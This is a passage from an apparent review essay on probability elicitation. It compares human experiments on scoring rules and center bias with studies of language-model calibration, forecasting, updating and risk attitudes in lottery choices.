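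Risk aversion could still be part of the explanation under the quadratic rule. In Melbourne, risk-averse participants reported closer to 0.5 than other participants when the reward was money, but not when it was chances of winning. When Armantier and Treich multiplied payments by ten, reports also moved about as far as would be expected from risk aversion. The lack of a correlation in Pittsburgh is weaker evidence than either result, because a few choices between gambles measure a person's risk attitude imprecisely.

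Participants who don't combine their chances into one overall probability may also hedge when paid in chances of winning, as they would when paid in dollars. The evidence from people therefore suggests that both risk aversion about money and a preference for similar payoffs in both outcomes influence quadratic reports, and that lottery payment doesn't remove the second influence.

### A different conclusion about gender and competition

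Shading can change what researchers conclude from reported beliefs. In 2007, Niederle and Vesterlund found that men were more likely than equally able women to enter a competition, and that men's greater confidence explained part of the difference. Danz and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 147 students in California. The students added two-digit numbers, first for 50 cents per correct answer and then in a tournament that paid $2 per correct answer, but only to the best of four people. They then chose one of the two payment schemes for another round. Finally, they reported their chances of having placed first, second, third and fourth in the tournament, for a chance at a $4 prize under the binarized rule.

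Among students who didn't see the chances of winning this prize, women rated their chance of placing first 15 points lower than men with similar scores. Among those who saw them, the gap was 4 points and not statistically significant. Men's reports were further from the middle to begin with, so they had more room to move toward it.

The two sets of reported beliefs also led to different explanations of why women competed less. Without the information, women were 26 percentage points less likely than men to choose the tournament, and accounting for reported beliefs reduced the gap to 15 points. With the information, accounting for beliefs changed the gap from 36 points to 38. A researcher with only the second set of reports would conclude that confidence did not explain any of the gap.

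Danz and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which some participants report the middle and the rest report what they believe. If half report the middle, a true 15-point gap in confidence between men and women shrinks to 7.5 points in the data. The reports then explain too little of the gap in tournament entry, so more of that gap looks like a difference in how much men and women like competing.

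But the samples were small. The two confidence gaps differ by 11 points, with a standard error of about 8, so chance could have produced much of the difference. Other evidence supports the reports made without information. Recalde and Vesterlund asked 263 people only to name their most likely rank, as in the original experiment. Women were again less confident, and accounting for this reduced the gap in tournament entry from 28 to 19 percent.

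### Attempts to replicate the Pittsburgh result

In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalyzed the original Pittsburgh data. They confirmed the center bias, and it held up in further checks. This makes an error in the original analysis less likely, but it can't show whether other people would behave the same way in another laboratory.

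Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment at the Technical University Bergakademie Freiberg. Participants would make five predictions about the UK National Lottery, in which players pick 6 numbers out of 59, so the true probabilities are known. Half would see in detail how the binarized rule worked, and everyone would also choose directly among its payoffs. Lehmann hoped to recruit 140 people at a conference in October 2025 but got eight. The registry entry contains no results, and eight people would be too few to settle the question.

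Healy and Kagel ran a larger experiment at Ohio State University. They gave 122 people the binarized rule, 122 a price list of choices between a bet and a lottery, and 63 no details of the incentives. Participants answered 11 questions alone and again with a partner. Each pair discussed its answers in an online chat, and Healy and Kagel searched the chats for signs that people were reporting something other than what they believed.

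Most people reported truthfully on easy questions. When 12 of the 20 balls in a jar were red, 97 percent of individuals under the binarized rule reported 60 percent, compared with 92 percent in each of the other groups. For a coin flip, 85 percent of individuals were correct under the binarized rule, 92 percent with the price list and 94 percent without details. Pairs did better, with at least 93 percent correct on both questions in every group.

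The chats contained little evidence of deliberate misreporting, though there was more under the binarized rule. In 18 of the 61 pairs using that rule, the partners experimented with the payoff calculator or departed from a belief they had stated, compared with 5 of 61 using the price list. They did this mostly on hard or subjective questions. One pair first thought that 90 percent of students at a prestigious university would know the capital of Australia, but moved their report further from the middle, to 100, because the calculator seemed to show a better chance of winning.

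Errors were common on harder questions in every group. When pairs had to apply Bayes' rule to a single draw, 60 percent were wrong under the binarized rule, 54 percent with the price list and 73 percent without details of the incentives. With two draws, more than 90 percent were wrong in every group. Withholding details of the incentives can't help people who don't know how to work out the answer.

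Healy and Kagel also gave 60 people a rule that rewards exaggeration. Someone who reports a probability of r has a chance r of winning if the event happens and 1 − r if it doesn't. With 12 red balls out of 20, reporting 100 percent instead of 60 would have raised the overall chance of winning from 52 to 60 percent, but 90 percent of individuals and every pair reported 60. Either they didn't notice that exaggerating would help or they didn't want to misstate the answer. So a high rate of truthful reports doesn't show that a payment rule works, because people may have told the truth under almost any rule.

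### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measured. Hossain and Okui, like Erkal and colleagues, mainly asked whether the binarized rule beats the quadratic rule, while Danz and colleagues asked whether people report the truth. Erkal's and Danz's teams found errors of about the same size. Erkal and colleagues found an average error of 0.10 under the binarized rule at probabilities other than 0.5. In the Information treatment run by Danz and colleagues, about 53 percent of reports at those probabilities were false, and the typical false report was off by 0.17, so the average error was about 0.09.

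The probabilities also differed. Healy and Kagel's easy probability questions had answers of 0.5 and 0.6, where there is little to gain from hedging. Under the standard binarized rule, the two chances of winning differ by 20 percentage points after a truthful report of 0.6 and by 60 after a report of 0.8. The Pittsburgh participants shaded their reports mostly at probabilities where this gap was at least 40 points. Their higher error rate at 0.5 needs another explanation, because it was nearly the same with and without information. Holt and Smith found similar error rates of 20 to 33 percent at 0.5 in a related urn task, using three other payment methods.

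Healy and Kagel suspect that the interface affected the Pittsburgh results. Participants there clicked on a slider, which can produce inexact answers, while those at Ohio State typed in a number. The Pittsburgh screen also updated the chances of winning as participants considered different reports, and it showed the true probability in small type that may have been easy to overlook. The slider alone can't explain the effect of information in Pittsburgh, since the No Information group used it too. More plausibly, the changing chances drew people's attention from the question to the payoffs.

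To test this, Healy and Kagel ran a follow-up on Prolific, a website that recruits study participants, with about 100 people in each of five groups. Two groups read in the instructions how the payment worked but saw no details when they made their reports. Healy and Kagel conclude that the Pittsburgh result is sensitive to the interface, but they ask others not to say that it failed to replicate. They had changed the participants, the input method, the pictures, the instructions and the calculator all at once, so they can't tell which change mattered.

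They also rescaled the binarized rule so that it paid as much on average as the price list. In his lecture slides, Healy shows how to do this by halving the quadratic score and adding a fixed chance of winning. This halves the gap between the two outcomes, so participants have less reason to hedge, but it also halves the already small penalty for misreporting.

One explanation that fits the evidence is that most people willingly report a probability they know, but some start to treat the report as a gamble when its payoffs are prominent and unequal. To test this directly, researchers could show participants the same probabilities, including 0.2 and 0.8, on both interfaces, with and without the chances of winning on the screen.

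### Is payment necessary?

Participants in the No Information treatment could still win $8 and knew that accuracy gave them the best chance of winning, so we can't infer from this treatment how people report without payment. Only one of the 60 asked to see the details of the payment rule afterward. They may have reported honestly because they trusted the advice, because honesty was easiest, or because the prize made them take the question seriously.

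The evidence on unpaid questions is mixed. Danz and colleagues cite several studies in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones, and Healy and Kagel associate unpaid questions with noisier answers and more reports of 50 percent. But in the online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, incentive-compatible methods did not always do better than simply asking, according to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*

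These results may differ because payment can encourage effort as well as discourage lying. When the experimenter has just told participants the probability, they can repeat it with little effort and have no obvious reason to lie. When they have to recall facts or work through evidence, payment may make them try harder. Online comparisons that use induced probabilities are therefore better evidence on whether payment distorts easy reports than on whether it improves difficult forecasts.

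### What experimenters recommend

Healy and Kagel recommend the price list over the binarized rule because the list doesn't require participants to combine probabilities. They would explain the list in the instructions, leave the payment details off the reporting screen, and tell participants that reporting truthfully maximizes their expected earnings.

The price list gives a weaker incentive for precision, so Healy and Leo have proposed a version with three options in each row: a bet on the event, a bet against it, and a lottery. This version matches the binarized rule's incentive without relying on the same assumption, but Healy and Kagel describe it in their slides as still awaiting data.

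Danz and colleagues are less comfortable with withholding details. Their Description treatment did almost as well as No Information, so experimenters can explain the rule without listing the chances for every report. But most participants probably didn't work out the incentives from the description. Danz and colleagues object that incentives are supposed to lead people toward the truth, and they fail to do that if people report honestly only when they don't understand the payment. The problem could affect many existing results, since about 70 percent of the 31 studies they reviewed gave participants some figures.

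They suggest asking simpler questions with larger penalties for a wrong answer. If a theory predicts that a player will change her move once she thinks her opponent is more than 30 percent likely to cooperate, the experimenter can ask whether her belief is above or below 30 percent. In other cases, it may be enough to ask which outcome is most likely and pay for a correct answer. The experimenter learns less about the exact belief, but the participant has an easier choice. Researchers who need exact probabilities can run their own study with and without a detailed description of the payoffs and check whether the reports and the conclusions drawn from them change.

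## Do language models report probabilities closer to 0.5 than the evidence warrants?

Language models sometimes report probabilities too close to 0.5, but they make the opposite error at least as often. The direction of the error depends on what the model is estimating, the kind of question and whether someone averages several answers. Almost all the prompts discussed here mention no payment, so a scoring rule can't be the source of these errors.

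Researchers have measured the probabilities that language models report in three tasks: forecasting an outside event, such as the result of a match; stating how confident they are that their own answer to a question is correct; and revising a forecast after reading new evidence. A model may be too cautious in one task and too bold in another.

The word "overconfident" causes further confusion because the same reports can be both overconfident and conservative. Suppose a model reports a 0.5 chance that each of its answers is right, and only 5 percent of them are. Most researchers would call the model overconfident because its reports are too high. The reports are also conservative because they are closer to 0.5 than they should be.

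The most common measure of calibration doesn't show the direction of the error at all. Expected calibration error sorts reports into bins, such as 0.6 to 0.7, and averages the gaps between the typical report in each bin and how often the events happened. A gap counts the same whether the reports were too cautious or too bold. A more informative test, called Platt scaling, adjusts every report by

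logit(new report) = a × logit(old report) + b.

When b is zero, a value of a above 1 pushes reports away from 0.5. When a is √3, for example, 0.6 becomes 0.67 and 0.8 becomes 0.92. If this adjustment makes the reports more accurate, the original reports were too close to 0.5.

### Forecasts made with the market price in view

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions from Kalshi, a market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 80 cents implies a probability of about 0.8. The paper's benchmark, Prophet Arena, covered 1,367 events, three quarters of them in sports. Every model received the same news summaries, the current market prices, and an instruction not to rely on market data alone.

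Yang and colleagues took a random subset of 100 events and plotted the models' reports against the prices in markets that resolved Yes. Most reports were close to the price, usually a little below it. The table shows how the pattern varied. The Brier score is the average squared error, so lower is better.

| Forecaster | Brier score, all events | Calibration error, all events | Reports compared with prices, markets that resolved Yes |
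|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | Slightly lower, close to the price throughout |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | Slightly lower, close to the price throughout |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | Sometimes higher around 0.5 to 0.6, clearly lower near 1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | Much lower near 1 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | |

Llama 4 Scout rarely reported a probability near 0 or 1, even when traders were almost certain. Yang and colleagues conclude that conservatism is common across models and that news sources cause it. But they compared the models' reports with market prices, not with reports from the same models without the news, so the effect of the sources can't be isolated from the plots.

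The plots also leave out every market that resolved No. If the price was 0.3 and a model reported 0.2, its report was lower than the price but further from 0.5. A general lean toward No would produce the same plots as conservatism, although another of their experiments makes such a lean unlikely. They asked each model separately for the probability of Yes and of No, converted the two answers to the same scale, and averaged them. This reduced calibration error in four of five models, which they interpret as a sign that models lean toward Yes.

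Yang and colleagues' calibration curves suggest that the weakest model, DeepSeek-R1, was overconfident at the extremes rather than reporting probabilities too close to 0.5. It had the highest calibration error (0.165), while OpenAI's o3 had the lowest (0.030). The two were similarly calibrated in the middle of the range, but o3 was much more reliable when it reported less than 0.1 or more than 0.9. Large errors at those extremes can only come from overconfidence, because a report of 0.95 can be at most 0.05 too low. DeepSeek-R1's Brier score was 0.303, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by reporting 0.5 every time.

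### Why a cautious forecast can be correct

A forecaster with less information than the market should usually give less extreme forecasts. Suppose traders price 100 events at 0.9 and another 100 at 0.3, and both prices are accurate. A model can't distinguish the two groups, but its information implies that about 120 of the 200 events will happen, so it reports 0.6 for each event. Its reports are perfectly calibrated but closer to 0.5 than either price.

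The model made the best use of the information it had by reporting 0.6 for every event, and moving its reports away from 0.5 would make them less accurate. Its reports look too low if we count only the events that happened. Ninety of these come from the first group and 30 from the second, so their average price is 0.75, which is 15 points above the model's report.

A model that can see the market price has less reason to be cautious. If a price of 0.9 is accurate and the model has nothing to add, it should report 0.9. But the price may be wrong, or the news may contain something traders missed, so a report of 0.8 isn't necessarily too conservative. Unless we know the true probabilities, we can only check by collecting many markets where the price was 0.9 and the model reported 0.8, and counting how often the event happened. The model was too conservative if the event happened 90 percent of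 the time, and improved on the price if it happened 80 percent of the time.

In Prophet Arena, GPT-5 was about as accurate as the market overall, so its departures from the market price did not obviously reduce its accuracy. Several leading models beat the market when they forecast far in advance, but the market was more accurate close to the end. The models could have matched the market then by copying the price from their prompts, so departing from it made them less accurate.

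Forecasts can also be close to 0.5 because the questions are hard. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave 100 questions to four models from 2024. With a plain prompt, the average report was 13.4 points from 50 percent. If reports with the spread they describe were calibrated, their expected Brier score would be about 0.214, because a calibrated report of r has an expected score of r(1 − r). The actual average was 0.216 across all 38 prompts, and the typical prompt did about as well as the plain one. The reports therefore seem to have been about as close to 0.5 as the models' information justified, although 100 questions is a small sample.

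### Newer forecasting results disagree

The clearest evidence that forecasts can be too close to 0.5 comes from *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a system that averages several forecasts for the same question. Platt scaling moved these averages away from 0.5 and improved the Brier score. The gains were largest for forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8, so the original averages were too close to 0.5.

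*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that a similar adjustment, Platt scaling with *a* fixed at √3, worsened the Brier score of averaged forecasts from 0.1517 to 0.1542. A value of √3 was therefore too large for those forecasts, but a smaller adjustment might have helped.

The kind of question may explain some of the disagreement. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that the model it tested tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of statistics. The DBnomics questions that Schoenegger and colleagues used include whether a French weather station will be warmer on one date than it was a week earlier. If the earlier day was unusually warm, the later one will probably be cooler, so a model that treats the question as a coin flip and reports 0.5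 is underconfident.

Other recent work mostly finds overconfidence. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports that models' stated probabilities were overconfident. When a model wrote out its reasoning before answering Yes or No, the probabilities it assigned to those two words often moved toward 0 or 1, probably because the reasoning already supported one answer.

*LEAP* (2026) examines questions with several possible answers. When a model produced its whole forecast in one step, it concentrated probability on a single option and was sharply overconfident when that option was wrong. The overconfidence gap grew from 13.3 to 23.3 points as the time between the evidence and the outcome increased. The models didn't lower their confidence enough as the future got harder to predict.

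Training and access to prices also affect calibration. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), training a Qwen3.5 model to research and forecast reduced its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 when it worked from evidence alone, and from 0.099 to 0.065 in a variant where it could see the market price. These figures don't show whether the model's probabilities had been too close to 0.5 or too far from it. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four agents made similar predictions for 104 matches and failed to beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply. A tendency found in one model may therefore be absent in another with similar skill.

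### Success and failure that don't add up to 100

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested 16 models on two kinds of scenarios. The first kind stated the relevant probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25 percent, and every model reported the stated figure, with no pull toward 0.5. These scenarios are the closest equivalent here to the induced probabilities in experiments with people.

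The second kind gave no probability. Cho and Koshiyama asked each model for the chance of success and, separately, for the chance of failure in 60 scenarios. They then calculated

Skew = success − (100 − failure).

A consistent model scores zero. Cho and Koshiyama call positive scores optimistic and negative scores pessimistic. Fourteen models had positive scores, from 4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to 16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored −5.1 and −7.7, respectively.

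These labels are questionable, because the formula adds the two answers and subtracts 100. A model that gives success and failure 60 percent each scores +20 without favoring either. In the paper's opening example, a model gives a startup a 70 percent chance of success and a 15 percent chance of failure, which scores −15 even though the low estimate of failure looks optimistic. A positive score is better evidence that the model overstates whichever outcome the question names, which fits the lean toward Yes in Prophet Arena.

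Skew also can't detect conservatism. If the right answers are 80 and 20 and a model reports 70 and 30, its answers still add up to 100, so its skew is zero. Answers of exactly 50 are more relevant, but Cho and Koshiyama treated them as refusals to judge and left them out. Their share ranged from 2 to 30 percent across models. Because the scenarios have no known answers, we can't tell how many of these reports should have been further from 50.

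### Confidence in the model's own answers

When language models estimate the probability that their own answers are correct, their estimates are usually too high. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on multiple-choice questions. They compared each base model, trained only to predict text, with a version trained to follow instructions.

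The first experiment measured the probability each model assigned to each of the four answer options. Instruction training raised accuracy by about 4 points and calibration error by 13 points on average. For the smaller Qwen3 model, calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.24. Using the chat format, which separates the user's messages from the model's, added almost 3 more points to the error.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues next tested whether presenting an answer as a model's own makes the model more confident in it. They showed each model a question and a possible answer, placing the answer either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier reply, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. On average, confidence in the same answer was 16 to 27 points higher when it appeared as the model's own, depending on how they measured confidence. The effect varied widely between models.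 When they asked for a percentage, the increase was 1.5 points for the larger Llama model and 35 points for the larger Qwen model.

These reports were too high, but not always too extreme. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of four options in turn, three of which were wrong. Raising the confidence in a wrong answer from 5 to 30 percent makes the report worse but moves it closer to 50 percent, while raising the confidence in a right answer from 70 to 95 percent moves the report away from 50.

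*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a test in which a leading model estimated its chances of resolving each of 87 open conjectures in mathematics. Its average estimate was 62 percent, but it resolved only nine, or about 10 percent. It gave 42 of the conjectures estimates between 50 and 59 percent and resolved about 5 percent of them, so those estimates were far too high and far too close to 50 percent. The model still ranked the conjectures better than chance. If we pick one conjecture that it resolved and one that it didn't, there is a 71 percent chance that it gave the resolved one the higher estimate.

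### When news arrives

The main test of updating suggests that models change their forecasts too little, but the evidence is weak. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, collected 1,613 pairs of forecasting questions and news items. They asked each model for a forecast without the news, then with it, and compared the change with the change in the average forecast on Metaculus, a website where people submit and revise predictions.

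They conclude that the models often moved in the right direction but not far enough. But in their own results, when the models stated probabilities before and after the news, the direction of the change matched the crowd's in only 22 to 35 percent of cases, with no change counted as a third direction. When asked directly whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best model matched the crowd in 49 percent of cases. On this task, the two larger reasoning models strongly favored no change, while the smallest responded erratically. The larger models generally did worse when given all the earlier news as well as the latest item.

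Several features of the test make it hard to judge how far the models should have moved:

- The crowd may have seen much more than one news item, so a model with only that item might be right to move less.
- Models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a change from 60 to 65 percent.
- The crowd's probabilities were on a different scale, because the formula Yuan and colleagues used turns certainty into 0.73.
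- All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, also describes models as updating conservatively and inconsistently. But newer models can respond strongly to very little evidence. When Cho and Koshiyama added one favorable sentence to a scenario, such as one mentioning a founder's ten years of experience, estimates rose by 13 to 15 points. An unfavorable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10 points. The correct size of these changes is unknown.

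Another of their tests checks only whether stronger evidence moves the estimate further in the expected direction, so it doesn't require knowing the correct probability. Five models got the order wrong in 27 to 47 percent of cases. The models' updates were therefore unreliable, even where we can't say whether they were too large or too small.

### What else could pull reports toward 0.5?

Risk aversion is one possible cause of conservative forecasts, and it is easier to test through models' choices between lotteries than through their forecasts. Four other explanations don't depend on a model's attitude to risk.

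Developers often use preference training, which teaches models to give answers that people rate highly. Most of the evidence suggests that this pushes forecasts away from 0.5, although it could pull them toward 0.5 if raters like cautious answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite work by Leng and colleagues, who found that the models used to score answers during this training often give higher scores to confident ones, whether or not they are correct.

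Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models with their further-trained chat versions. Skew fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen pairs and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama pairs. Further training can therefore change probability reports a great deal, and in opposite directions. But neither comparison measured whether such training moves forecasts of outside events toward 0.5.

Language models may have learned to hedge from people, who often hedge when they write about the future. In Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, asking models to act as expert forecasters moved their forecasts further from 50 percent, from an average distance of 13.4 points to 17.1, with almost no effect on accuracy. We would expect this if the models were imitating a bolder kind of writer. But asking them to reason step by step had nearly the same effect, so imitation may not be the reason.

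Imitation could also cause the opposite error. Xiong and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, suggest that models are overconfident because they copy how people express certainty. Turning probabilities into words is a separate source of error. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) found in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* that nine models chose words such as "likely" that matched the probabilities poorly, even when the prompt supplied the relevant figures.

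Averaging several answers from a model can give a probability too close to 0.5, even when none of the answers is mistaken. Suppose two runs start from an even chance and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies odds of 4 to 1. Both runs report 0.8, so their average is also 0.8. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. If both runs had found the same evidence, 0.8 would be correct.

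This may explain why pushing averages away from 0.5 helped in *AIA Forecaster* but not in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. It can't explain all conservative reports, because Prophet Arena found them without averaging. When Yang and colleagues averaged each model's answers to four versions of the prompt, accuracy barely changed, since the answers were already similar.

Schoenegger and colleagues found almost no sign that warning models against overconfidence makes them more cautious. Their forecasts were on average 13.7 points from 50 percent with the warning and 13.4 points without it, and accuracy didn't change. A warning about anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial number, reduced the distance to 11.9 points, again with no clear effect on accuracy. Telling the models to use Bayesian reasoning increased it to 19.9 points and made the forecasts significantly less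 accurate.

These models were from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. The Prophet Arena prompt also included a more specific instruction not to rely on market data alone. That gave models a reason to depart from the market price even when they had no better information. Running the same questions with and without that instruction would show how much of the gap it caused.

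## Are language models risk averse when they choose between lotteries?

Many language models choose as if they were risk averse, but most of the newest ones come close to maximizing expected value. Older models often turn down a gamble for a sure amount smaller than the gamble's average payoff. Irrelevant changes in wording can affect how often they do so. Risk aversion could therefore explain some conservative reports, but a model's lottery choices are an unreliable basis for predicting what probability it will state.

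### Risk aversion without money

When a prompt offers a language model a choice between a sure $9 and a coin flip for $20, the model receives neither. Calling it risk averse therefore means only that it regularly chooses a sure amount over a gamble that is worth more on average. The term doesn't imply that the model wants money or dislikes uncertainty. A model that takes the sure amount only when it is listed first is responding to the order of the options, so its choices don't show an attitude to risk.

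Researchers can sometimes measure how strongly a language model prefers an option, as well as which option it chooses. The model gives a numerical score to every possible next word or piece of a word, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this formula is identical to a standard economic model of noisy choice, with the scores as utilities. If a model can answer only A or B and answers A 73 percent of the time at the standard setting, A's score is about one unit higher than B's. Researchers can read the scores directly for models with published weights. For other models, they ask the same question many times and count the answers.

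### From a menu of lotteries to a coefficient

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, with survey respondents in four cities. In Nanjing, 145 people each made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. The safer one paid 2 or 1.6, and the riskier one paid 3.85 or 0.1. The chance of the higher amount was 10 percent for both lotteries in the first choice and rose by 10 percentage points with each later choice.

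In the fourth row, the safer lottery is worth 1.76 on average and the riskier one 1.60. In the fifth row, the safer lottery is worth 1.80 and the riskier one 1.98. A risk-neutral chooser therefore takes the safer lottery in the first four rows and the riskier one from the fifth row on.

Suppose a model takes it six times before switching. Song and colleagues use the utility function x^(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ), where ρ is zero for a risk-neutral chooser and larger for a more risk-averse one. With ρ = 0.5, the value of a payoff is proportional to its square root, and the sixth row gives

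safer: 0.6 × √2 + 0.4 × √1.6 = 1.35
riskier: 0.6 × √3.85 + 0.4 × √0.1 = 1.30.

The safer lottery is still better. In the seventh row, the safer lottery has a value of 1.37 and the riskier one has a value of 1.47. A coefficient of 0.5 fits the model's choices, but so do nearby values. Solving for the ρ that makes the two lotteries equally good in each row gives the full range of coefficients for each switching point.

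| Safer choices before switching | Range of ρ |
|---|---|
| 3 | −0.49 to −0.14 |
| 4 | −0.14 to 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 |

The other cities used similar menus with different amounts. Song and colleagues report these average coefficients:

| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
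| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

In Nanjing, GPT-4o's coefficient corresponds to choosing the safer option just one more time than people's does. The gap is much larger in Sydney, where one gamble was a coin flip between 0.5 and 20, worth 10.25 on average. Someone with the human coefficient would value it at about 7.3, and someone with GPT-4o's coefficient at about 1.7. Song and colleagues conclude that both models are generally more risk averse than people, but o1-mini was less risk averse than people in Hong Kong.

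These coefficients may be weak evidence of the models' own default risk attitudes. The prompts assigned each model the role of a survey respondent with a given age, gender, education, income and city, so the results show how cautious the models portrayed such people as being.

### What newer models choose

Buchanan and Foster left out the persona. They asked twelve models that were available in June 2026 to choose between two annual portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. The models had to answer with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster assume that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, has the value

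μ − β(μ² + σ²),

and they estimate the β that best explains each model's choices. A positive β means risk aversion.

For example, portfolio A returns 6 percent with a standard deviation of 10, and portfolio B returns 10 percent with a standard deviation of 30. B's return is 4 points higher, but its term in brackets is 1,000, compared with 136 for A. The two are equally good when β is 4/864, or about 0.0046. GPT-4o, with a β of 0.007, should lean toward A, and the larger Qwen 3 model, with a β of 0.003, should lean toward B.

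All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 to 0.011. But several, including GPT-4o, were already old, and none used an extended reasoning mode.

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, tested more recent models by offering them a choice between a coin flip for 20 tokens and sure amounts from 5 to 15. They estimated each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it treats as equal to the gamble. For full-size OpenAI models, this rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

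Mikaelson and colleagues treat a switching point of 9.49 as perfectly risk neutral, although the coin flip is worth 10, probably because the sure amounts were whole numbers. A model that gambles when the sure amount is 9 and takes the sure amount when it is 10 has a switching point of about 9.5. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports the same pattern: when the two options had equal expected values, most models took the sure one. This is a much weaker tendency than giving up expected value for safety. Five of them, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took the gamble in at least 94 percent of cases where it was worth more and in at most 10 percent where it was worth less.

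Two Anthropic models are exceptions to the trend. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 was more risk averse than the other leading models, and that its attitude depended more on the kind of decision. Claude Opus 5.5 was even more extreme and often refused to choose. A refusal isn't necessarily risk aversion, though, because a model may decline to gamble on someone's behalf whatever the odds.

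### What changes the estimates

Wording can matter more than the choice of model. Buchanan and Foster repeated their experiment with the options in a compact table and with slightly different verbs and nouns. They also told some models to explain their reasoning before choosing. The table shows β multiplied by 1,000.

| Model | Original wording | Compact table | Neutral wording | Reasoning first |
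|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 | |

Llama 3.1 8B was one of the most risk-averse models with the original wording and almost risk neutral with the compact table. Gemma 4 hardly changed. The estimate for Ministral was almost four times the one for Qwen with the original wording, but the two were close with either alternative wording.

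The order of the options also affected choices, so Buchanan and Foster presented every pair in both orders to cancel this out. When one portfolio had a higher return and less risk, seven open-weight models always chose it. When the portfolios were about equally attractive, the models chose by position 42 percent of the time, picking the first option in both orders or the second in both.

Most leading models are now much less sensitive to such details. Mikaelson and colleagues rewrote their coin-flip question in dozens of ways and changed the order and format of the options. The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 moved by less than 0.2 tokens. Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent moved by 0.95 tokens when the order changed and by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the model saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. Larger shifts mean less stability, so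 these results contradict the paper's description of Opus 5 as the more stable model.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the choices of 20 models with those of 360 people. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.86 or higher with those of a chooser who maximizes expected payoff. For leading conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, the correlation was below 0.5. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggest that mathematical training explains this difference. A small Qwen 2.5 model behaved like the reasoning models in its mathematical version but not in its ordinary chat version.

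Asking a model for an explanation is not a substitute for that training. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, doing so lowered β for two models and raised it for two others. Ge and colleagues found that models usually came closer to maximizing expected payoff when they gave a one-sentence reason than when they gave a mathematical explanation or none.

Instruction training can make a model's lottery choices easier to predict with a utility function. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted many kinds of utility function to models' choices and tested them on new lotteries. The best function predicted 70 percent of choices by the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 94 percent by its instruction-trained version. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 75 and 83 percent. A coefficient fitted to a base model's choices may therefore describe a very weak pattern.

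The fit was even worse for a reasoning version of Llama, at 60 percent, which seems to conflict with the orderly choices that Ge and colleagues found. This may be because some of the lotteries in Wang and colleagues' experiment had equal expected values. A model that chooses by expected value alone has no basis for choosing between two such lotteries, so no utility function can predict which one it will pick.

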